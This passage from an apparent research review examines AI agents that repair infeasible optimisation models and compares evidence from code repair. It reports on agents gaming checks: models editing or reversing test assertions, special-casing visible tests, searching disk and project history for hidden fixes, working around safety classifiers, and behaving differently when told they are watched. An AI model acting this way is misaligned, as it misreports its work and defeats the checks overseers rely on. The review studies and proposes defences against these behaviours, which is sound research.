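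*OptiChat* gives the example of a chemical plant that can't reach 99% purity with its current resources. Raising the conversion rate of the reaction would make the model feasible, but the plant usually can't do that. It may be able to persuade its business partners to accept a lower purity.

In the factory with 145 units on order, a planner who chose to relax the budget would learn that it has to rise by \$120, which is what the company needs to know. The method works less well on the typing error, because raising the \$60 budget by the smallest workable amount, \$100, still leaves a wrong figure. It is better to ask "Is \$60 the approved overtime budget?" than "May the budget rise by \$100?", because someone would then check the record.

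In the 2023 paper's study, 8 inexperienced users worked on 20 infeasible models and 7 experienced users worked on 38. Both groups found the tool effective for understanding the models. This is encouraging, but these were test models, with no customer or budget holder who could object to the changes users chose.

For the current version, the researchers recruited 29 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with at least a year's experience in optimisation. They described a set of models in writing and diagnosed the infeasible ones. Their most common estimate for an infeasible model was 23 to 55 minutes, while the tool took less than a minute. Most of the experts' time probably went on the writing, since feasible models, which need no diagnosis, took 18 to 40 minutes. Diagnosis seems to have added only 5 to 15 minutes.

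The experts also wrote 172 questions with reference answers. On questions about restoring feasibility, the two best language models chose the right function and the right figure to adjust 89.7% of the time. When they had to write their own code instead of calling ready-made functions, one got none right and the other got a third right.

Across all types of question, 65% of the errors by OpenAI's o3 were logic errors, which include valid commands that refer to the wrong part of the model. A planner who asks about regular capacity could receive an answer about overtime capacity, with no error message. So the tool should show the constraint's name and its old and new values before anyone approves a change.

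### Offering several compromises

The routing system in *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* offers the user up to ten plans that make different compromises between route cost and broken rules. Each plan comes with a suggested change to the original request. The user can pick one or rewrite the request and run the search again.

Applied to the factory, the same idea would produce a menu like this:

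| Overtime spending | Units delivered | Units short |
|---|---|---|
| \$600 | 137.5 | 7.5 |
| \$640 | 140 | 5 |
| \$720 | 145 | 0 |

A manager might prefer the middle row, perhaps because one customer is happy to wait for five units, but a tool that adjusts a single figure until the model works would never show that option.

However, the suggested changes can loosen constraints more than the plan requires. The system's prompt calls for only the most demanding value of each violated constraint. If one van is 20 units over its limit and another is 5 over, the suggestion is to raise the limit by 20 for every van. The manager may have meant to allow only those two exceptions, but later runs could then overload the whole fleet.

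The researchers tested the system on 50 types of infeasible routing problem. All four example requests they print limit the load on each route to "0 units", and two also limit the length of each route to zero. Someone who sends such a request needs to be asked whether the zero is a mistake, not offered a range of compromises. Systems also score higher for offering a wide spread of compromises, which puts *OptiChat* at a disadvantage because it returns only one repair. The paper reports no test with transport planners.

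### Explanations that leave out options

Any constraint in an IIS might be the one to change, so an explanation that omits some of them also leaves out some of the choices. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* measures how often this happens in contrastive explanations, which are explanations of why a plan does one thing rather than another. For example, a student might ask why a degree plan doesn't put Programming Fundamentals in semester 4.

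The method turns the student's question into a constraint that puts the course in semester 4, and it requires the new plan to be at least as good as the old one. If no such plan exists, the solver computes an IIS, and a language model explains it. In this example, the IIS contains eight of the university's rules, covering prerequisites, compulsory courses and the seasons in which courses run. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned three of these rules when it received them as a plain list, and all eight when it received a graph that linked rules with variables in common.

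On average, explanations based on a plain list mentioned 64% of the reasons in degree planning and 69% in project scheduling. The graph raised these figures to 84% and 85%. A list was enough when a conflict had fewer than five reasons, but explanations of larger conflicts left out much more. The average conflict in *OptiRepair* is more than twice that size, so a planner there could easily miss an option.

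The explanations are also hard to read. With or without the graph, those for degree planning scored nearly 21 on an index that estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs.

A language model may even report a conflict that doesn't exist. When the student asked why the course wasn't in semester 3, the model wrongly cited prerequisites. The solver-based method finds no IIS in this case and correctly reports that semester 3 would have worked equally well. In a factory, a false reason like this could lead a planner to drop a good option. The solver should therefore determine whether an option is possible, and the language model should only describe the result. The paper leaves a study with real students to future work.

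### Does asking defeat the purpose?

Companies use these agents to save expert time, and an agent that refers every conflict to a person saves less of it. But it still saves time, mostly for optimisation specialists, because software can find a conflict quickly. Someone who knows the customer or controls the budget then chooses which constraint to change, which may take only a phone call.

Whether asking a manager is worthwhile depends on how often the agent would otherwise choose wrongly. Suppose each missing unit costs the factory \$40 in contract penalties. Cutting the order by 7.5 units then costs \$300, while the extra overtime costs \$120, so the wrong choice wastes \$180. If asking takes \$30 of a manager's time, it saves money on average when the agent would choose wrongly more than one time in six. This assumes that the manager chooses correctly and is available, but a manager may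 not be available when a plan has to be ready overnight.

A company can reduce the interruptions by deciding some cases in advance. It might let the agent exceed the overtime budget by up to \$150 and require it to ask about anything larger. The person who answers also needs the authority to make that decision. A planner who cuts an order to protect the budget may be breaking a promise made by the sales department, just as an agent would.

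### Whether reviewers notice a bad repair

A more serious objection is that people may approve a plausible relaxation without understanding it. A busy manager could easily accept the cut to the retailer's \$8 storage cost in *OptiRepair*, for example. If most proposals are sound, reviewers also have less reason to look closely at the next one.

No published study seems to have measured how often planners approve a bad relaxation of a business model. The closest experiments come from automated planning, in which software works out a sequence of actions to achieve a set of goals. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a study in which participants choose which goals to enforce. Each goal is worth points, and participants try to reach the highest total. The software works out beforehand which goals conflict and which sets of goals a participant could give up to resolve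 the conflicts.

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) studies a task closer to an approval decision. Participants receive a set of priorities and judge whether a robot's proposed route is the best one for those priorities.

In both experiments the researchers supply the values, so participants only have to work out which option fits those values. A manager choosing between a customer's order and a budget, however, has to know what each is worth. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) explains that researchers supply the values because often only experts have real preferences about the plans, and experts are hard to recruit. Its own study therefore used artificial preferences, and the paper acknowledges that this contradicts its assumption that a score can't express what users want.

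In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), 94.8% of 39 respondents preferred a concise explanation of why a delivery plan was impossible over one that listed several failed plans. Reviewers are more likely to read a short explanation, but it may omit the fact that would have made them refuse.

For now, the case for human approval rests on who has the right to decide, and there is little evidence that reviewers catch bad repairs. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving working planners a batch of proposed repairs, some of which break a contract on file, and counting how many of those the planners approve. Half the planners could see only the proposed change, and the other half could also see the alternatives and the figures behind them.

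## Does the fault lie in the check or in the agent? Evidence from code repair

An organisation whose repair agent deletes constraints can tighten the check or change the agent. Code repair offers better evidence on this choice than optimisation does, because researchers have run very different repair programs against the same tests and the same program against different tests.

### Patches from a blind search

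Before language models could write useful code, GenProg repaired C programs by making small random edits, running the test suite, and building further edits on the versions that passed the most tests. When a version passed every test, GenProg returned the changes as a patch. Nothing in the search represented what the program was for. In 2012, its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in real software.

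In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They ran each patched program on the test inputs, compared its output with the correct output, and judged whether each passing patch was a correct repair. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a branch to go one way, or making a function return early.

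| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (new system, run on all 105) | 27 | 3 |

So a program that can do nothing but delete matched or beat all three systems.

Many of the reported fixes failed because the original test setup accepted programs that gave wrong answers. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error, not that the image was right. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of the language. If a patch's random edits broke PHP badly enough to crash the script, the setup could count the crash as a pass.

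Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or inserting one early exit. Often the failing test was the only one that used a feature, so a patch could pass by removing that feature. In libtiff, a check against oversized numbers sometimes fired when it shouldn't. One test covered that mistake, but none covered a case where the check had to fire. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that lets a remote attacker run code. The factory's overtime budget is vulnerable in the same way, since today's orders never test it.

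An earlier study found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that most GenProg patches simply delete code, which makes them easy to maintain. Nothing in the earlier study shows whether the developers noticed that the patches were wrong.

### Is the check to blame?

GenProg has no intentions, but it deleted features much as language models now delete tests and constraints. This similarity might suggest that the check is at fault and the agent hardly matters, because any search that runs until the tests pass would find the deletions that the tests allow.

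A weak check is indeed enough to produce deletions with no intent behind them. But the agent still affects how many of the accepted repairs are wrong. Suppose each attempt gives a correct repair with probability $c$ and a wrong repair that passes with probability $w$. If the agent stops at the first pass, the share of accepted repairs that are wrong is

$$\frac{w}{c+w}.$$

Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 105 (about 95%) were wrong. A stricter check lowers $w$. A better agent can also lower $w$, by proposing wrong patches that pass less often, and can raise $c$.

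Qi and colleagues made the check stricter by correcting the test setup and adding tests that exposed the wrong patches, then reran GenProg on the defects where it had gone wrong. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added tests for those as well, GenProg produced no patches. The better tests had eliminated the wrong repairs, but GenProg found no correct ones. Similarly, an optimisation agent that could only delete constraints would fail every time under a perfect soundness check, which is safer than returning unsound plans but doesn't repair anything.

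Changing the agent raised the number of correct repairs. Prophet, a later system, learned from past human patches which edits tend to be correct, and searched a larger range of edits than GenProg. It correctly repaired 14 defects on the same benchmark, compared with two for GenProg. Human developers also worked with these weak test suites, but they usually wrote correct patches because they knew things about the program that the tests didn't check.

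Researchers call the problem patch overfitting, meaning that a patch passes the tests without correctly fixing the defect. A common response is to hold some tests back from the search and run them only on the finished patch. A held-out test catches a deletion only if it uses the deleted feature, so this method depends on someone having thought to test that feature.

Another response is to forbid suspicious kinds of edit, such as removing a statement. Kali's results show that GenProg repaired only two defects correctly, both by deleting code. Banning deletions would have blocked all of GenProg's correct repairs along with nearly all of its incorrect ones.

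### Tasks that no agent can pass honestly

Language models have more ways to pass tests than GenProg had. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, distinguishes two of them. Test-oracle tampering means changing whatever judges the program, such as the tests, their assertions or the expected outputs. Visible-test overfitting, also called special-casing, means writing code that works only on the tests the agent can see, for instance by returning the expected answer for a particular test input.

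To compare agents under one check, researchers need to know which passes are wrong without arguing over each one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) sets $c$ to zero by changing the tests for tasks from two coding benchmarks so that no program can both follow the written description and pass. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in a single test, say from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version adds a second test that contradicts an existing one.

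The benchmark has 103 short algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench, each in both versions. The agent can read and edit the tests and submit several times. It is instructed not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if it finds a flawed one. Because any pass goes against the description, Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate. Like "feasibility gaming", the term describes a result, regardless of its cause.

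On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. GPT-4.1 passed so rarely that two full sets of runs produced only 13 transcripts to classify. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods, including special-casing and code that made comparisons succeed whatever the values. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the meaning of an assertion and added a comment justifying the change.

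These rates measure how often an agent passes tasks that can't be passed honestly. They overstate the problem for ordinary work, where most tasks have a correct solution. But some tasks are impossible by accident. When Ghosh reran part of the benchmark in 2026, one of the unaltered LiveCodeBench tasks had a test that contradicted the task's description, and in three runs the agent changed its code to satisfy the test. The contradictory planning problems in NLP4LP are also accidental.

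A low rate is also ambiguous, because it may mean that a model stops when it should or that it lacks the skill to pass by any means. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally had higher rates, which would fit either explanation.

### The same tasks, three models from one developer

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gives clearer evidence that models differ. He ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, with the same tools and limits. No model passed a conflicting task. On the one-off tasks, the rates were far apart:

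| Model | Impossible one-off tasks passed | Unaltered tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 29 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | not run |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 57 of 60 |

On the 60 one-off tasks that Sonnet and Haiku both attempted, Sonnet passed 22 and Haiku 2. Lack of skill can't explain Haiku's low rate, because it solved nearly all of the unaltered problems, which is much harder than adding a special case for one test input. Both models faced the same check, so the difference must come from the models. The pass rates also don't track capability, since Opus, the strongest of the three, had a rate close to Haiku's.

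Anthropic publishes similar rates in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. *Reward Hacking*, a web page summarising the Claude Mythos Preview card, gives rates on impossible coding problems with and without an instruction not to game the tests. The technology site All Things How reports the corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | No added instruction | With an instruction against gaming |
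|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 look identical by default, but when the instruction is added, one has three times the rate of the other. A company choosing between them using only the default rates would miss this difference.

The smaller differences may be noise. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, so each could rest on as few as 40 attempts, in which case the gap between 45% and 37.5% would be three attempts. Published results can also contain mistakes. Anthropic (2025) corrected the impossible-task results in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more than three months after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely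 claim to have finished a task.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, an informal comparison on the forum LessWrong, tested five models on the same scenarios, only some of which involved code. OpenAI's o3 gamed them by far the most, often even when told not to. One of the five models also served as the judge, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain.

Still, a model's cheating rate varies with the setting. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. Both sets used the same type of alteration but differed in task size, tools and the wording of the instructions. Zhong and colleagues found that agents with more tools generally cheated more. A company therefore can't assume that a model will delete constraints in a planning model at the same rate as it cheats on a coding benchmark.

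### What one added sentence changes

Changing the instructions is another test, because it leaves both the check and the trained model unchanged. Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, all of which forbade editing the tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop if a test was flawed, explain why, and not tailor the code to the tests. Between the loosest and the strictest, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's from above 85% to 33%. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original problems.

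Both models still had rates above 85% with a version that left out the request to pass the tests. The loosest version therefore does not fully explain this result, even though nobody can both follow the description and pass all the tests when the two conflict.

Stricter instructions had less effect on longer tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, moving from loose to strict instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Cheating can even be more common with an instruction against it. In impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24% of cases without the anti-gaming instruction and 31.6% with it, according to *Reward Hacking*.

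Ghosh added single sentences to Sonnet 5.5's instructions and reran the same 60 one-off tasks:

| Added sentence | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full session | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

The model's success on the unaltered tasks didn't change.

The last row shows that writing the rule down nearly eliminated the behaviour. This supports the argument in *OptiRepair* that agents return bad repairs because nobody has specified what a good one is. But the sentence about recording, which adds nothing about what counts as a good program, still removed almost three quarters of the bad passes. So the lack of a specification can't be the only reason Sonnet special-cased those tests. Training may have linked mentions of oversight with more careful work, though the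 experiment can't confirm this.

The practical lesson for someone running an optimisation agent is to try instructing it not to remove or disable a constraint merely to reach OPTIMAL. The instruction is easy to add and cheap to test, since all of Ghosh's studies together cost about \$318 in model fees. The effect may differ in size elsewhere, because the experiment covered one model on short problems, and the SWE-bench results suggest that instructions matter less in large tasks.

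### Protecting and hiding the tests

Zhong and colleagues also kept the models the same and changed their access to the tests. Making the tests read-only stopped the agent from passing by editing them. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly passed that way. It did not stop special-casing or rigged comparisons, which involve only the agent's own code.

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but it lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because honest agents use tests to find out what a program should do. Agents could still use read-only tests for this purpose.

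Read-only tests resemble locked constraints but block good work less often than locked constraints do, because a correct code repair rarely needs to change a test. Hidden tests are easier to adapt to optimisation, since a company could solve the repaired model using demand figures the agent never sees.

Hiding the tests and the answer doesn't stop agents from looking for them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. Every model had the same tools and instructions, could read the code but not change it, and had no network access. Gui had also removed the later versions of each project that contained the fix. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer by searching the project's history for the official fix or searching the rest of the disk. Attempts were rare on the easier problems,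 and the models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

The protection worked in these runs because the answer wasn't there. The attempts would matter on an ordinary developer's machine, where searching the disk can reach other projects and passwords.

Gui's count probably includes some honest work. His most serious category covers queries about installed software packages, but one of the 20 tasks is to fix a package's dependencies, and an engineer might well make such a query to do that. He also chose tasks hard enough to provoke the behaviour, so his count doesn't measure how common it is in everyday use.

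Gui argues that the models learned to search for answers as a shortcut during training, where careless environments had left the official fix accessible. The traces can't prove this because they don't cover training. If he is right, the agent's fault began as a fault in an earlier check. A company that buys the model can repair its own check but can't undo that training. An agent trained on the *ORLoopBench* reward as printed could develop a similar fault, because that reward scores deleting a constraint as highly as relaxing it correctly. The agent could then keep deleting constraints at a company whose own rules are much stricter.

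A lock in software can also fail. Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls. These cases and a related problem made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 was trying to complete the user's task. For constraints that matter, the program that applies the edits should run outside the agent's reach and compare the final model with the locked original.

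### More attempts, or permission to stop

Reporting failures to an agent and letting it try again increases correct solutions a little and cheating slightly more. Averaged over the models that Zhong and colleagues tested, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

Ghosh found no sign that agents turn to special-casing after a run of failures. In 16 of 55 cases, the special case was already in the first version of the code, before the agent had run any test. The number of failed test runs beforehand predicted special-casing no better than chance. Sonnet and the others apparently read the tests, found the contradictory one and wrote code to fit it. A limit on retries would therefore fail to prevent many of these cases, though it would still remove some opportunities for special-casing.

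In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, while Gui saw more attempts to find the answer on hard problems. But Gui's count includes failed attempts, whereas ImpossibleBench counts only passes, and an agent has to understand a large project before it can pass by any method.

Letting agents end the run had a much larger effect than limiting submissions. In the main experiment, the instructions told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, but the loop kept returning failed results and waiting for another submission. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the run immediately by reporting that the task needed a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the solvable tasks dropped slightly.

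A small pilot by Ghosh suggests the same. Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run locally, repaired toy programs whose tests contradicted each other, and could submit its work as "done" or "not done". With no rule about the tests, it edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and admitted this in its report. When told not to edit the tests and to say so if they couldn't all pass, it reported "not done" in all 12 runs. Without the request to say so, and with extra pressure to finish in half the runs, it claimed "done" in 4 of 12.

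The nine edits in the pilot aren't clearly wrong. If two tests contradict each other, one of them has to change, and an agent that changes one and tells the user has acted much as a good colleague would. A planner could likewise accept an optimisation agent dropping a constraint if the agent named the constraint in its report.

*OptiRepair* and *ORLoopBench* offer no exit of this kind. Adding one would be simple, because the solver has already proved that the constraints conflict and the agent could hand over the IIS. Researchers would then need to count how often agents take the exit on problems that have a correct repair, since an agent that always stopped would avoid deleting constraints but never fix a model.

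## Can a deletion be told from a correct repair?

A company can't simply reject every repair that deletes a constraint, because deletion is sometimes the correct repair. The impossible minimum order in *OptiRepair* is one example. Another is fault type D in *ORLoopBench*, where the saboteur also adds a constraint that the agent should remove.

The broken code doesn't show whether a deletion is right. Suppose the factory's model has the correct overtime budget of \$600 but also the constraint $o \ge 40$. Forty units of overtime cost \$640, so the model is infeasible. If a clerk copied that minimum from another plant's model, the agent should delete it. If a union agreement guarantees the staff that much overtime, deleting it would break the agreement. The code, the solver status and the IIS are the same in both cases.

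Testing the new plan against the broken model doesn't distinguish a deletion from a correct repair either, because both would fail. A detector has to compare the repair with the intended problem.

### Tracing each change to the problem

The most direct method is to account for every changed constraint:

1. Save the broken model before the agent starts.
2. Compare it with the final model and list every constraint that the agent removed, added or changed, with the old and new figures.
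3. For each one, look for the sentence, contract or record behind it.
4. Restore a constraint that has a source, query one that has none, and take any disputed figure from the source.

This exposes a missing overtime budget even when today's plan is correct. It also handles the union example, as long as somebody has the agreement on file.

*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* describes OPT-Kraken, a program that automates much of this for optimisation models written by language models. It extracts each requirement from the problem description with its supporting text and records the figures separately. It then checks for requirements missing from the model and for constraints that the description doesn't support. It also compares the mathematics with the code, and the figures in both with the description. Its 24 error categories include one for missing constraints and another for unsupported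 ones, which can justifiably be deleted.

OPT-Kraken checks for errors without access to the solver's status or the objective value, so it can't treat an OPTIMAL status as evidence that a model is correct. If the description gives the overtime budget as \$600 and the code has \$60, OPT-Kraken can find the mismatch before anyone runs the solver.

In a test on 801 models that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote, OPT-Kraken flagged 94.1% of those with wrong answers. This figure counts "unresolved" verdicts as well as "error" verdicts, so a program that returned "unresolved" for every model would score 100%.

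*SAC-Opt* also reconstructs the requirements that the code appears to implement, compares them with the original ones, and corrects only the parts that differ. This raised average accuracy by 7.7% on seven datasets. It still leaves many errors, since OPT-Kraken raised the accuracy of SAC-Opt's finished models from 48.1% to 57.2%.

Tracing works poorly for rules that nobody wrote down. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maximum-flow problem, where the goal is to find how much can pass through a network. Whatever flows into a junction must flow out again, but a problem description may not mention this because specialists take it for granted. A program that deleted every constraint it couldn't trace to the description would delete this one.

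Liu and colleagues propose identifying the standard problem type and comparing the model with its usual formulation. This helps with flow-balance constraints, but not with a company's own unwritten rules. If a constraint has no source, the agent should ask about it before deleting it.

### Checking the objective value and the plan

Comparing the objective value with a known correct one is simpler but misses many deletions. Li and Hai deleted single constraints from correct models and obtained 846 faulty ones, of which 42% still had the correct objective value.

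Optimisation models that language models write from scratch have the same problem. *OptArgus* includes 6,292 such models that operations research experts labelled for errors. Depending on the language model, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the correct objective value still contained a mistake.

A company without a known value can instead test the plan itself, as Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, do. Their benchmark gives language models 200 planning problems and requires a finished plan, without a solver. A checking program then works in four steps:

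1. It reads the plan and rejects unknown names, negative quantities and missing entries.
2. It tests every stated rule separately, including special requests such as keeping a particular facility open, and reports each violation.
3. It recalculates the objective from the decisions and ignores the total that the language model reported.
4. It compares the result with the best value that Gurobi has proved possible, and allows a difference of 0.1%.

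GPT-5.2-pro, the best of six models, obeyed every rule in 65.0% of the problems. The failures were mistakes in planning, not repair, but the first three steps would also work on a plan from a repaired optimisation model. The third step would also expose an agent that had lowered a storage cost to make a plan look cheaper, because the program would use the original cost.

The plan test passes the factory's plan when the budget is missing, since 10 units of overtime cost only \$160. That result is more reassuring than it may seem. Let $F$ be the plans that the correct model allows and $F'$ those that the repaired model allows. Suppose that the agent only removed or loosened constraints, so that $F'$ contains all of $F$, and that its best plan $x^*$ obeys every true rule. Then

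$$f(x^*) = \min_{x \in F'} f(x) \le \min_{x \in F} f(x) \le f(x^*).$$

The three values must be equal, so $x^*$ is also the best plan in the correct model. A company that will use the model once can safely carry out such a plan despite the missing constraint, but one that will solve the model again next month still has to find that constraint.

The argument fails if the agent also changed the costs or left a faulty constraint in place, because the plan might then obey every rule and still cost more than necessary. The argument also depends on a correct list of rules. If the list repeats the mistyped \$60, the test will reject the correct plan.

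### Changing a figure and solving again

Changing the figure in a constraint can also show that the constraint is missing, if the answer stays the same. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests generated models this way. In Li and Hai's comparison, this method raised false alarms on more than half of the correct models but caught 86.8% of the 846 deletions.

Li and Hai's own tests, which avoid those false alarms, caught only 42.9% of the deletions. These included all 270 for which a trusted version of the model had confirmed that a zero capacity or a very high requirement should make the model infeasible. Without a trusted version, the tests caught none of the 846 deletions, because they had to take the list of constraints from the edited model, which no longer contained the deleted one. A company that wants to use these tests on repairs therefore has to keep a list of the constraints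 somewhere the agent can't edit it.

*OptiLoop* (2026) includes a check that takes less computation because it doesn't need the solver. A program looks for cost-like fields that appear in the input data but nowhere in the generated code. In the factory example, this could catch a deleted overtime budget if the figure came from a data file and the program classified it as a cost. An agent would escape the check by raising the figure to \$6,000, or by leaving in a line of code that reads the budget without using it.

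### Five repairs of the factory

The table shows these methods applied to the factory with the mistyped \$60 budget and 110 units on order. All five repairs return OPTIMAL. The objective test allows a difference of up to 5%.

| Repair | List of constraints | Objective value | Plan against the rules | Demand of 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the budget to \$600 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
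| Drop demand | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Drop regular capacity | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Drop the budget | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Raise the budget to \$160 | fails | passes | passes | passes |

In the last column, a repair passes if the model becomes infeasible, as the correct one does.

Testing reveals the missing budget only at demands above 137.5 units and up to 150. At or below 137.5 units, both models have a solution. Above 150, both are infeasible because the two shifts together can't meet the demand. Someone who tested demands of 130 and 160 would notice nothing wrong.

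Testing with a demand of 120 can show that a budget of \$160 is too strict, because only the correct model then has a solution. Testing with a demand of 145 can't show this. A good set of tests therefore needs some figures for which the model should have no solution and others for which it should have one.

The list of constraints catches every bad repair in the table, but only if somebody compares the figures as well as the names.

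### Comparing every plan

If a program can compare all the plans that two models allow, nobody has to guess a demand that reveals a difference between them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *ORSMT* with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. They ask it for a plan that one model allows and the other forbids, then swap the models and repeat the query. If neither kind of plan exists, the models allow the same plans. Further queries check whether both models rank those plans in the same order.

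In the factory, this would expose the missing budget at today's demand of 110. The solver would never choose a plan as wasteful as 100 regular and 40 overtime units, but the repaired model allows it and the correct one doesn't. The reverse query would expose the \$160 budget, because the model with that budget forbids 20 units of overtime, which the correct one allows.

Zhang and colleagues also use the method to identify redundant constraints, which a program can safely delete. A constraint is redundant if every plan that obeys the others also obeys it. With a \$600 budget, the factory can afford at most 37.5 units of overtime, so its overtime capacity of 50 is redundant. They tested 340,289 constraints in a collection of standard models and found that about 4% were redundant.

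Such a proof holds only for the current figures. If management later raised the budget to \$900, the factory could afford 56.25 units, and a model without the capacity limit would produce a plan with more overtime than the plant can work. A company that reuses its models should keep redundant constraints, or at least retest them whenever the figures change.

The method reached a verdict within ten seconds on 94.6% of 3,034 problems. The share fell to 82.8% for models with 100 to 999 constraints, a range that includes many supply-chain models, and to 4 of 14 for larger models. A company could allow more than ten seconds for an important model.

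Exact comparison still needs a correct reference. Zhang and colleagues mostly compare a language model's written mathematics with its code, and both can omit the same rule. After their repairs, the two matched in 88.2% of the outputs, but only 40.2% also had the right answer. They can also check requirements in the problem description if a program or a person has translated them into formulas, but any requirement that hasn't been translated stays undecided.

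Zhang and colleagues also used their verdicts to assess other detectors, including the test in *ReLoop* that changes a figure. That test gave a result for only 803 of 18,204 outputs. Among those, it flagged 86% of the pairs whose mathematics and code disagreed, and at least 86% of the pairs that matched. Some of the matching pairs were wrong about the problem itself, so not all of those alarms were false, but the result still gives little reason to trust the test's alarms.

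### A second model as reviewer

A language model can compare the problem description with the repaired optimisation model and look for differences, without anyone translating the requirements first. Opt-Verifier uses several prompts for this. One is for summarising the problem's type and requirements, another for summarising the generated model in the same way from the model alone, and a third for comparing the two summaries. Two more are for checking the solution, one by describing the plan in words and the other by looking for violations or absurdities. A final prompt is for revising the model in response to the comments.

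In the factory example, the review of the solution should catch a plan to make nothing for customers who ordered 110 units. When the budget is missing, the plan is still correct, so only the comparison of requirements could reveal the deletion.

Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 64.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 50.6% for the best earlier method based on prompts. That measures final answers after revision and doesn't show how often the reviewers were right. Zhang and colleagues measured their alarms directly, on 1,905 outputs whose mathematics and code disagreed and 7,867 whose mathematics and code matched:

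| Opt-Verifier's check | Disagreeing outputs flagged | Matching outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of requirements | 86.9% | 58.2% |
| Review of the solution | 85.7% | 89.0% |

The last column overstates the false alarms, since 3,279 of the matching outputs didn't have a confirmed right answer. But even if the comparison of requirements had flagged all of those, it would also have flagged at least 28% of the matching outputs with right answers. The same calculation gives at least 81% for the review of the solution. In one case, the reviewer rejected a correct minimum cost of 34 in favour of an alternative whose listed costs added up to 37.

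OptArgus instead uses a coordinating model that sends each case to specialist reviewers for the objective, the variables, the constraints or the code, and then combines their findings. The reviewers work from a catalogue of 83 kinds of error, 31 of which concern constraints. Compared with a single reviewer, OptArgus raised fewer false alarms on 484 correct optimisation models and located errors more accurately in 1,266 models where the researchers had introduced them. It also detected errors better in the 6,292 real outputs.

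The choice of language model matters a great deal. Li and Hai gave several reviewers the same 132 models with introduced errors and 60 correct ones:

| Reviewer | Faulty models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one answer | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, vote of five answers | 93.2% | 11.7% |
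| Li and Hai's solver tests | 47.7% | 0% |

Even with the vote of five, many alarms would be false if most repairs were sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 repairs are bad. At these rates, the reviewer would flag 93 of the bad repairs and 105 of the good ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Many of the false alarms in the test occurred because the reviewer objected to fractional quantities that the reference model allowed. A company could reduce these by stating which quantities must be whole numbers.

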